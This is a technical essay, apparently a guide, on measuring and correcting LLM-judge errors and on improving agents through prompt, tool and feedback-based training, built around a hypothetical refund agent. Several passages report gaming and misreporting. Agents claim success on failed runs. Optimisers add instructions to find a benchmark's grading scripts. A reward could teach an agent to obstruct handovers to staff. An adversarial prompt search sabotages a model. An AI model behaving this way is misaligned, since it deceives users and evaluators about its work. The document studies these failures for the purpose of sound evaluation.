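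Kappa also depends on the share of runs that are good. If the agent improved until 95% of its runs succeeded, and s and f stayed the same, agreement would rise to 91% and kappa would fall to 0.39. Someone watching kappa would think the judge had got worse, when only the agent had changed.

Neither figure shows whether a judge's errors are good answers rejected or bad answers accepted. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of answers to legal questions agreed with people 88.3% of the time, a rate similar to that of the shop's judge. But the paper's table of verdicts gives a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-pass rate of only 0.03, so its judge errs mostly by rejecting good answers, unlike the shop's judge, which accepts bad ones. The team should therefore report s and f, with the number of labels used to estimate each.

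The team must also decide whether to count items or whole runs. The 96% agreement in *SkillForgeBench* refers to single decisions. If each run has five independent items and agreement on each is 96%, about 18% of runs will have at least one disputed item. The shop uses whole-run verdicts to decide which versions to release, so it needs s and f for whole runs. It can use the item-level figures to find which question the judge gets wrong.

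### Correcting the pass rate

In October the judge passes 74% of runs. Let q be this pass rate and p the true success rate. The judge's passes consist of good runs that it recognised and bad runs that it let through:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = p(s − f), and so

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With q = 0.74, s = 0.92 and f = 0.30, the true success rate is 0.44/0.62, or 0.71. The judge wrongly passes 8.7% of all runs and wrongly fails 5.7%, and the difference accounts for the three-point gap between q and the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

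The size and direction of the error depend on the agent's true success rate. At 79%, the shop's false passes and false fails would cancel out, and above that the judge would understate success. For a weak system the error can be large. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a small judge with access to reference answers passed 17.0% of wrong answers and failed 7.3% of correct ones. The measured accuracy was 32.5%, which the formula corrects to about 20%.

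An imperfect judge also makes real differences look smaller. If s and f are the same for two versions of the agent, the difference in their scores is the true difference multiplied by s − f. At the shop, a real improvement of 10 points would appear as 6.2 points.

### How far to trust the corrected figure

The corrected 71% looks precise, but it rests on 200 labels. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, which in the notation used here is

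Var(p) = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of runs that the judge graded, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes. With n = 10,000, m₀ = 50 and m₁ = 150, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 79%, so it includes the uncorrected 74%. The 10,000 graded runs add almost nothing to the uncertainty. More than half of it comes from estimating the false-pass rate on only 50 failures.

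This margin of 8 points is wider than the 6 points the shop would get by labelling 200 new runs in October and ignoring the judge. The correction becomes worthwhile as labels accumulate. With 1,000 labels in the same proportions, the margin falls below 4 points. If the shop has new labels anyway, it can combine them with the judge's scores by starting from the pass rate from the human labels and adjusting it for the difference between the judge's pass rate on the labelled runs and its rate on all runs. This method, called prediction-powered inference, would bring the margin down to about 5 points with 200 new labels.

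With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible values. For one film catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Comparing two corrected figures is harder still, because both are uncertain. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the interval for a corrected difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that it couldn't support a headline result.

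Reusing old labels is safe only if s and f haven't changed. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good runs changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether a run is good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that this condition can fail badly when the answers come from different models. On biology questions, s − f for one judge was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with another's. In one comparison, using the same error rates to correct both models' results gave the wrong winner with high confidence.

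The same thing could happen at the shop. Suppose a new version succeeds as often as the old one, 71% of the time, but writes more convincing messages, so the judge passes 45% of its failures instead of 30%. Its raw score rises from 74% to 78%. Correcting both scores with the old error rates leaves the new version at 78% but lowers the old one to 71%, so the false gain grows from four points to seven. The team therefore needs labelled runs from each version it compares, especially if it used the judge's scores to develop the new version, since that can create errors that the old labels don't contain.

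Bodhwani and colleagues measured how often such comparisons go wrong. Across 25 agents of very different ability, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ranking. But among pairs whose true success rates differed by less than 10 points, it ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time, with an interval of 12% to 50%. Declining to pick a winner when the scores were within sampling noise cut the error to 14.8% on the remaining pairs. Two successive versions of one agent will usually be close, so a high correlation across many agents is weak evidence that the judge can tell which version is better.

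### Known biases

Recent comparisons mostly find judges too generous. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judges wrongly passed three runs for every one they wrongly failed, and among the strongest judges the ratio was two to one. Their verdicts depended far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failed runs that ended with the agent claiming success. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines agents that handle transactions for real users, the judge caught only about a fifth of failure patterns. When such a judge reports almost no failures, the true rate remains unknown.

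A judge's leniency varies with the task as well as the model. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges scored answers 2 to 7 points out of 100 higher than human experts did, and GPT-5.4 was the exception. But GPT-5.4 was lenient in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested an assistant that answers students' questions about policy. Its average score for correctness was 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.24 from people, and its agreement with them was low (kappa 0.14). Its average score for whether answers kept to the source text was almost the same as theirs. So the shop can't take its judge's error rates from someone else's study, even one that used the same model.

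An LLM judge is more likely to pass a wrong answer when it has no reference answer to compare it with. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to incorrect answers. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and on a subset that people had also labelled, the new verdicts were generally closer to the human ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that, without a reference, the ratings from 12 judge models changed from one attempt to the next and clustered near the top of the scale, so good and mediocre answers got similar scores.

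When there is no reference answer, giving the judge the relevant facts can provide much of the same benefit. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this on 500 pairs of answers, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on good answers and on bad ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and a judge with neither facts nor a reference scored 0.645. The relevant facts raised the score to 0.852 and a reference answer raised it to 0.919, though part of the reference's advantage came from correct answers that repeated it. This supports the shop's choice to give its judge the refund policy and payment entries.

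Judges can also be wrong about how serious a fault is. Wahi describes a contract clause with an illegal 36-month term and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon too. In his code reviews, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive. Telling the judge to read more carefully would probably not have helped, because it had detected the fault but treated it as a strength.

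A judge can also fail a correct answer because of its wording. In another of Wahi's cases, the agent and the human reviewer rejected the same clause for different but valid reasons, and the judge failed the agent for leaving out a stock phrase. Errors like this lower the judge's sensitivity.

It is harder to detect when a judge favours models from its own family, because those models may really be better. Bodhwani and colleagues compared a judge from Anthropic with one from OpenAI. On a seven-point scale, Anthropic's judge scored all agents higher, but the gap was 0.75 points wider for agents built on Anthropic's models. This didn't disrupt the overall ranking, but it could lift an agent over a fixed pass mark. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple check for teams with three judges, which is to count how often each judge alone passes an answer that the other two fail,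 and see whether this happens more with its own provider's models.

Two studies give further evidence that averaging a panel of judges doesn't remove the errors they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that another kind of grading model made on health answers. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with an expected 27.5% if their errors had been independent. Bodhwani and colleagues averaged four judges and got the same 31% error rate on close pairs as the best single judge.

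Estimating each judge's error rates from human labels may work better than voting. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports that this kept the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best 14-model ensemble, with only five labelled datasets. But when Bodhwani and colleagues recalibrated their judges, the gains disappeared on data they hadn't used for the recalibration.

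### Whether rewriting the rubric helps

An obvious response to a biased judge is to give it better instructions. Wahi tried this in six rounds with a judge that rated the code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. He measured how often it gave exactly the reference score, and its average distance from that score. The table adds the number of exact matches that each percentage represents:

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Matches out of 54 | Average error |
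|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for subscription leaks in interface code | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of editing the rubric brought no improvement. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording and only made the judge write its rationale before its score. He thinks this helped because a judge that scores first then invents reasons to justify the score. This is plausible, and reversing the order takes almost no effort, so the shop's rubric requires the evidence before the verdict.

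The numbers only weakly support it, however. Round 6 gained five directories over round 5, and only three over the original rubric. Even if no score got worse, a standard test for paired results gives a p-value of 0.06 for a gain of five and 0.25 for a gain of three. Wahi reports that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, so the gain is probably not just variation between attempts. But it could still depend on which directories he sampled. The lower average error is somewhat better evidence, because it reflects the size of each miss. No round combined the new order with the original rubric.

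Another limitation is that senior engineers supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 directories. A model that Wahi had tuned to their scores labelled the other 39. The new order may have brought the judge closer to that model rather than to the engineers. He discloses this, and also that all his agents and judges came from one model family.

Wahi also reports that a judge prompt tuned on 15 directories reached 80% exact agreement on them but only 51.9% on all 54. He attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt had adapted to those 15 cases. If the 15 are among the 54, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But the model apparently labelled those 39, so the change of labeller may explain some of the drop. Either way, 80% was the wrong figure to expect on new code. The shop should revise its rubric on one set of labelled runs and measure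 s and f on another.

Other work suggests that editing a judge's prompt or rubric can help. Kleinkop and colleagues used 600 online shopping conversations to simulate a change in what a judge had to score. They found that repeatedly rewriting the judge's prompt could restore its accuracy, but their program had human scores for every conversation, which a working shop would not have. Lin and colleagues let a model revise a rubric using human ratings, but kept an edit only if it also resolved similar disagreements in other cases.

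A sensible edit can make a judge worse. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a judge's agreement with people fell from 92% to 89% on 93 answers after researchers told it not to reward long answers. The judge began to treat length as a sign of correctness instead of checking the facts. The difference is only about three answers, but the fifth item of the shop's rubric contains a similar instruction. The team should compare the judge with and without that instruction on labelled runs before relying on it.

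## Using the scores to change prompts, tools and code

Once the shop knows how often its judge is right, it can use the grades to improve the agent. But a failing grade rarely shows the cause. The agent may have refused a valid claim because of a sentence in its instructions, a confusing tool or a bug, and each needs a different repair. The easiest repairs change the text and software around the model without changing its weights.

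### From a group of failures to one edit

In the shop's sample of 100 failed runs, the largest group was 31 valid claims that the agent refused after misreading the delivery date. Someone compared the 31 traces and found that the order tool writes dates with the month first (these details are invented). For one parcel that arrived on 3 April, the tool returned 04/03, which the agent read as 4 March. When the customer wrote on 20 April, 17 days after delivery, the agent counted 47 days and refused the claim as late.

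In 29 of the 31 failed traces, both numbers in the date were 12 or lower, so either could be the month. Before blaming the date format, the reviewer also checks runs that passed. If the agent handles unambiguous dates such as 04/23 correctly, the format is probably the cause of those 29 failures. The other two need a separate explanation.

The shop could fix the problem in three places:

- The agent's instructions. A new sentence could explain that the tool puts the month first. This takes a minute, but the agent still has to apply the rule and count the days.
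- The tool's description, which agents read before they call the tool. The same sentence would then reach every agent that uses the tool.
- The tool's code. The tool could return the number of days between delivery and the customer's first message, so that the agent doesn't have to interpret a date or do arithmetic.

The third option takes the most programming but leaves the least room for error. The shop adds one field with the number of days and keeps the old date field for other software that reads it. It then replays the 31 failures along with many runs that passed, including claims that really were late. Without the late claims, an edit that made the agent accept every claim would seem to work.

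The deadline check in the shop's rubric also counts days. If the tool reuses the grader's code, a bug in that code would give the agent and the grader the same wrong count, and the run would pass. The shop should write the tool and the grader's check separately and have a person check a few dates by hand.

Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *AT-AT*, describe almost the same repair. In one simulated airline task, a customer claims to have booked 10 hours ago and demands a full refund. The original reservation tool returned only the booking date, and the agent believed the customer, cancelled the booking and paid the refund, even though its instructions contained the current date. The edited tool returned the time since booking, about 321 hours, and a field marking the booking as outside the 24-hour limit. With that output, the same model refused the refund. The researchers picked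 this single pair of runs as an illustration.

### Letting a program search for a better prompt

A person can work through one large group of failures this way, but not dozens of small ones every week. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated the work for prompts. Their program, also called GEPA, works as follows:

1. Split the graded cases into a learning set and a comparison set, and score the current prompt on the comparison set.
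2. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first holds only the current one, and run the agent with it on a few learning cases.
3. Give a second model the prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message or a failed rubric item. This model works out which part of the prompt led to the failures and rewrites it. If the agent has several prompts, GEPA changes one at a time.
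4. Run the new prompt on the same few cases, and discard it if the average score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, add the prompt to the pool, score it on the whole comparison set and return to step 2.
6. When the budget of runs is gone, return the prompt with the highest average on the comparison set.

The written feedback matters because a score alone contains little information. If the agent cites a clause that doesn't cover gifts during a refund run, a score of zero shows only that the run failed. A note describing the mistake gives the second model something to fix.

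In step 2, GEPA chooses among several prompts instead of always picking the best one, because a search that keeps refining one prompt tends to get stuck. It keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one case, unless another prompt does at least as well on every case and better on some. Suppose prompt A passes cases 1, 2 and 3, prompt B passes 1 and 2, and prompt C passes only 4. GEPA drops B, because A passes every case that B passes, plus case 3. It keeps C despite its low average, because C may contain a lesson that A lacks. It picks A three times as often as C, because A leads on three cases and C on one. On four tasks, this rule improved the average score by 12.4 points. Always picking the best prompt gained 6.1 points, and keeping the top four prompts gained 5.1.

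The main comparison is with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and the table gives test scores in percent:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
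| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA's average score is about 6 points higher than that from training the model's weights, but training was clearly better on AIME. The researchers didn't train the weights of GPT-4.1 Mini. On that model, GEPA raised scores by an average of 12.2 points, compared with 5.6 for MIPROv2, an earlier program that chooses instructions and worked examples together.

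GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used an average of 3,936, or about a sixth as many. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. But someone running the search can't know then that no better prompt will follow, so the shop should plan for the 3,936-run average. GEPA uses most of its runs to compare candidate prompts.

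Those runs would also be harder for the shop to produce and score. A program can rerun a benchmark's tasks any number of times, but a refund conversation happens once, so the shop would need simulated customers to repeat it and its own LLM judge to score it. The search could then select changes that score well only because the judge makes mistakes.

A search can also make the agent worse. One variant of GEPA, which combines parts of different prompts, helped GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench from 36.9% to 28.2%. Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, looking for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. A few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut its score on AIME from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its replies with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. The shop therefore has to test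 even edits that look harmless.

### Editing tools that many agents share

Teams that maintain a tool often can't change the agents that call it. AT-AT, the Netflix system behind the airline example, is for these teams. It gives a coding agent the tools' source code and a set of graded traces. The coding agent looks for places where the tools hindered the agents, then edits the tools' descriptions and, if the team allows it, their code. Its instructions forbid it to put task identifiers or expected answers into the tools. Other software then checks that the edited files still work and that no other files have changed. The process is a single pass over old traces and needs no new runs.

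Ravichandran and colleagues tested the edited tools on simulated customers in three industries, with 30 attempts at each held-out task. In telecoms, the success rate rose from 29.5% to 36.8%, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). It rose from 52.2% to 59.2% in the airline industry and fell from 77.0% to 74.7% in retail, but both changes could be noise.

The retail result is the most relevant to a shop. The researchers had a model review 24 failed runs from each industry, and it attributed most of the retail failures to poor reasoning by the agent after the tools had returned the right information. It estimated that better tool code could fix failures in 3.1% of retail runs and 8.9% of telecoms runs. Before editing its tools, the shop can count how many of its own failures better tool code could fix. Its date problem is a good candidate for a tool fix, but a better tool won't help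 when the agent misapplies a policy it already has.

Changes to code appear to have mattered more than changes to descriptions. When the coding agent could change only descriptions, the telecoms rate reached just 31.2%, though this version also received the traces in a different form. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits instead of Claude Opus 4.7, the telecoms rate rose to 47.6% but the airline rate fell to 47.3%. The researchers produced one set of tools with each model, so the results don't show how much a second attempt would have differed.

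GEPA gained nothing in this comparison, but the researchers allowed it only one round of rewriting, which removes most of its search. In retail it returned the tools unchanged, yet they scored 0.9 points lower than the originals, so a difference of that size can be noise. Ravichandran and colleagues also cite FAPO, a recent program that uses a coding agent to improve prompts, as having outperformed GEPA.

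Netflix then tried AT-AT on three of its production servers, which offer internal search tools to agents. The tasks were opening requests from two weeks of real traffic. The researchers replayed them with one model as the agent and another as the user, and edited only the tools' descriptions. The results on held-out tasks were:

| | Developer search | Chat search | Engineering guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
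| Tasks passed | 8 of 10, then 8 | 0 of 5, then 0 | 6 of 11, then 8 |
| Answer quality | 88.3%, then 80.0% | 37.7%, then 36.7% | 64.7%, then 69.0% |
| Tool errors | 15, then 10 | 73, then 37 | 0, then 0 |
| Average cost of a session | $0.956, then $0.737 | $0.442, then $0.276 | $0.288, then $0.235 |

Costs fell by 18% to 38% across the three servers, and the agents made fewer tool calls. One edit to the chat tools told agents to look up a channel's identifier before searching it, which would prevent failed calls. The evidence for better answers is weak. There were two more passes out of 11, but with only one run before and one after, that could easily be chance. The quality of answers from developer search fell by 8 points. An LLM judge decided the passes, using criteria that the same model had written from the request alone.

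The average reward on the chat server rose from 22.3% to 35.1%, although the agent didn't complete any tasks before or after the edits. The reward could rise without more success because the researchers give a failed run up to half a point, depending on the share of its tool calls that return no error.

### Finding the stage that failed

An agent that answers from help articles has to find candidate articles, rank them and choose one, and it can fail at any of these stages. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* uses traces of customer-service conversations to find out where it fails. In a sample of 309 past queries, the search included the right article in its top 50 results 96.8% of the time, but the ranking model put it first only 56.3% of the time. Switching the language model from Qwen3.5-27B to GPT-4o changed the accuracy of the final choice by less than one point.

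People and models review the failed conversations together and produce a fix for each, such as a corrected article, a training example for the ranking model or a change to a prompt or rule. The team tests these fixes on separate conversations before adopting them.

The biggest repair was to retrain the ranking model, a small component separate from the language model. It then put the right article first for 28 of 37 held-out queries (75.7%), up from 21 (56.8%). On a sealed set of 200 conversations, retraining raised the share of correct first results from 69.4% to 79.2%, but the share of conversations handled correctly rose only from 86.5% to 88.5%, or about four conversations. The language model sees several articles, so it had presumably already been choosing the right one in many cases where the ranking was wrong. The shop should therefore judge an edit by whole runs, even if the edit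 affects only one component.

Another experiment kept the old ranking model and trained the language model that makes the final choice. This raised the share of correct conversations to 90.5%, about four more correct conversations than retraining the ranking model produced. The difference is too small to show which is better, but the result suggests that changing a model's weights is sometimes worth the effort.

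After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of the new system's conversations correct, compared with 79.0% for the system it replaced. Since the two systems differ in many ways, this doesn't show how much the trace-based repairs contributed.

### Turning traces into tests and a work order

In OpenAI's worked example, an analyst agent answers five questions about a fictional company. A model reads the agent's traces, along with comments from a reviewer and from another model, and writes tests that can combine exact text matches with a judge's rubric. HALO, an open-source package, then examines the traces, comments and test results together and produces a ranked list of changes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to make. The whole process takes about 20 minutes.

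The example doesn't show that the loop improves an agent. OpenAI wrote the reviewer's comments into the program in advance, the existing agent passed all five tests, and the example ends before anyone runs a revised agent.

The example shows how errors can get into such a loop. In one comment, the reviewer asks the agent to mention the company's "rising burn", meaning that it is spending its cash faster. The company's files give only one figure for monthly spending and no trend, yet the description of the resulting test repeats the word "rising". OpenAI recommends that experts check generated tests before a team relies on them, which would have caught this mistake.

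HALO's first recommendation is to build key facts and rules about sources into the agent's harness. A rule to trust finance records over the board's presentation could help with any company. Stored facts about this company's revenue would help the agent pass the same five tests, but would be useless for the next company.

Microsoft (2026) announced a hosted version of the loop in June, as a private preview for Foundry customers. Microsoft says the product scores an agent against set criteria, generates alternative configurations and ranks them so that the customer can deploy the best. The vendor's own account, *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry*, presents this as a way to fix faults without breaking everything else.

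When a product ranks many configurations, the winner's score tends to be too high. Suppose 20 configurations all succeed 71% of the time, and the shop tests each on a different 100 requests. The standard error of each score is √(0.71 × 0.29/100), or about 4.5 points, and the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 8 points too high. The shop would mistake this error for an improvement, so it has to test the winner again on new cases.

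### Whether the gains carry over

An edit that fixes current failures may not help with later ones. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested this on 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works at a computer's command line. They gave three optimisers 200 runs each to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 of the tasks, then tested the resulting agents on all 22. Each optimiser then got another 200 runs to improve its agent on the full set.

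GEPA edited only the prompt. Meta Harness used a coding agent to edit the harness's code. RELAI-VCL could edit both, and rejected any change that broke a task the agent had already solved. Each agent attempted each task twice, so the reported percentages convert to these numbers of passes:

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round one | 10 new tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round two |
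|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

(The original agent had no second round. The paper gives the rate on new tasks only for RELAI-VCL, and the other figures in that column come from subtraction.)

All three optimisers improved the agent on the tasks they worked on, but GEPA's version did worse than the original on new tasks. The likely reason is its prompt, which grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round. The additions included lessons for three named tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. These lessons help little on other tasks and may distract the agent. But the numbers are small. Wang and colleagues stress that GEPA's agent fell below the original on the full set of 22 tasks, but the difference was one attempt,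 with 24 passes instead of 25.

Meta Harness made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command has finished, and its agent did best on the new tasks. In the second round, every new version scored worse than the existing one, yet the final evaluation used one of the new versions. A rule to keep the current version unless a new one scores higher would have prevented the loss.

Wang and colleagues link RELAI-VCL's lead to its rule against accepting changes that break solved tasks. The rule is sensible, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. RELAI-VCL could also change more of the agent than its rivals, and the researchers didn't test it without the rule. All three researchers work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL.

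Some of RELAI-VCL's edits also add instructions to look for the scripts that check the agent's work, and GEPA's prompt contains similar advice. If the agent can see these scripts, reading them could help it with any task in the same benchmark, including new ones. It wouldn't help with real users' requests, which come without such scripts. Part of the gain on new tasks may therefore come from knowing how the benchmark scores agents.

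Gains also have to hold up when the model changes. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. Its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Ravichandran and colleagues ran AT-AT on traces from five different models and tested the edited tools with all five. The average success rate rose by 1.7 points for the airline and 2.6 in retail, and fell by 0.8 in telecoms, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The shop can keep its edits when it changes models, but it should measure their effect again.

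Refund failures are more alike than the Terminal-Bench tasks because they involve the same tools and policies. Wang and colleagues warn that optimisers could exploit such similarities to find shortcuts that work only in one domain. Someone at the shop should read each new prompt for lines that mention a particular order, product or date from a failed run. The shop can also withhold one kind of case, such as gift returns, from the optimiser and check that the edited agent handles those cases at least as well as before.

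## Using users' reactions as the training signal

The graders above apply criteria that the shop wrote. Customers also react to the agent without any rubric when they thank it, argue with it, ask for a person or close the window. Some companies turn these reactions into a reward, a number the model is trained to increase. This needs no reviewers, and the signal comes from the people the agent is supposed to help. But users can only react to what they see at the time. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way will probably be pleased, even if the shop never pays it.

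### What users leave behind

| Reaction | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up, heart or thumbs down | Whether the user liked a reply | Everyone who doesn't rate, and faults the user can't see |
| Edit kept or reverted | Whether the work seemed good enough to keep | Bugs nobody has found yet, and good work dropped after a change of plan |
| Annoyed follow-up | That something went wrong, and often what | Users who give up without complaining |
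| Request for a human | That the user didn't trust the agent to settle the matter | Whether a handover was the right decision |
| Abandonment | That the user stopped | Why |

Users rarely rate messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a heart. If the shop's agent sent five messages in each of its 10,000 weekly conversations, it would get about 50 hearts a week at that rate. Those hearts would also be unrepresentative, because Meta's users mostly give them in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often to say goodbye.

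Kept edits are far more plentiful, since every edit a coding agent makes is either kept or removed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final saved versions. Presumably some of the rest was wrong and some was a useful step towards better code. Users may also keep code that nobody has read. *SWE-Touch* (2026) notes that users find it harder to follow agents' changes across a whole project as the agents become more capable.

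Follow-up messages are the most informative reaction because users often explain in them what went wrong. *SWE-chat* (2026) distinguishes corrections, rejections, failure reports and interruptions. In one of its examples, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. An LLM judge that relies on the agent's own report would probably have passed that run.

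Software can easily misread these messages, though. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) computes a reward from keywords, so "incorrect" and "redo" lower it, while "thanks" and "continue" raise it. The method shrinks the reward when the new message has little in common with what came before. "Thanks, but the money still isn't there" would earn the agent some credit for the word "thanks". *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a better test, in which a judge decides whether the person is reacting against the agent's work or claims, based on what the agent had just done and not the tone alone. A polite question about a case the agent overlooked counts as pushback, but a curt request for the next step doesn't.

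Requests for a human need similar care. If training penalized all of them, the agent could improve its score by making the shop's staff hard to reach. The shop's rubric already checks transfers against the policy, so the shop can rely on that instead.

A user's silence is hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025), which reproduces Cursor's earlier training method for code completion, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't accept it within 10 seconds. That is a reasonable guess for a suggestion on the screen, although the programmer may sometimes have been distracted. It is harder to guess why a customer asking for a refund stops writing, since they may be satisfied or may have given up.

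In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for the retailer JD.com. They discarded cases where the customer changed the subject or left, because these provide little information about the recommendations. Yet one of their examples of a complete rejection is a customer who neither replied nor bought anything. He had asked for clothes that could arrive the same day, and the agent had listed clothes that would arrive the next day. The agent's obvious mistake makes the rejection believable, and the customer's silence adds little evidence.

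Some harm appears only after the conversation ends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, notes that people who act on advice and later regret it may never return to say so. The shop's customer might notice the missing refund two weeks later and phone the bank. Even a person who reads the whole conversation can be fooled, as Bodhwani and colleagues' lay raters were.

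### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions, a method they call real-time reinforcement learning. One cycle goes like this:

1. The current version serves users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
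4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Outsiders can't judge the rewards because Cursor hasn't published the formula. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano declined to describe the reward signal for Composer's main training. He said only that, for the live method, the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad with the model's output.

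Cassano also explained why Cursor doesn't train on users' reactions alone. People won't use a bad model, so it would get no reactions to learn from. Composer first learns to reason and call tools on simulated tasks, where a strange answer wastes some computing time but doesn't affect users. Once the model is good, Cursor refines it with live training.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Reinforcement learning estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the model's average reward. The average is over what the current model does, so the ideal data are runs by that same model, which researchers call on-policy data. A run from an older version has to count more or less than once, by the factor

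w = (probability of the run under the current model) / (probability under the old model)

Suppose an old version of the shop's agent asked for a photo in 1% of damage claims and the current version asks in 20%. All else equal, each old run with a photo request would have to count 20 times, so the reactions of a few unusually cheerful or angry customers could determine what the model learns. Trainers can cap this weight, which makes training more stable but the estimate less accurate. And if the current model has a new fault, old runs contain no reactions to it.

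Jackson and colleagues add that old data make it easier to push a behaviour too far. If the old agent asked for too few photos, its runs will show that asking leads to better results. Continued training on those runs will keep raising the number of requests, even after the agent asks often enough. Only the reactions of customers using the current version can show that the requests have become a nuisance.

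Even fresh reactions are noisy. In simulation, a trainer can run one task 16 or 128 times and reward the attempts that score above the group's average, as GRPO does. A real user asks once, so a bad reaction may mean a bad answer or just a hard request. RLinf therefore replaced GRPO with a method that uses each reward directly, which adds noise. Cursor compensates with very large batches, and Cassano called the process "pretty inefficient" because processors sit idle while the company waits for data from the current version.

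The shop has too little traffic to copy this. At about 80 million tokens a week, it would need more than 12 weeks to collect even one billion. By then, the shop would probably have replaced the version that produced the oldest conversations.

### What Cursor gained

Cursor reports these results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one:

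| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The company measured these changes itself and gives no margins of error, numbers of users or starting values. It also doesn't say whether the percentages are relative. If they are, and half of all edits used to stay in the code, the new share would be 51.1%. Cursor has enough traffic that a difference of that size could easily be real, but readers can't check it.

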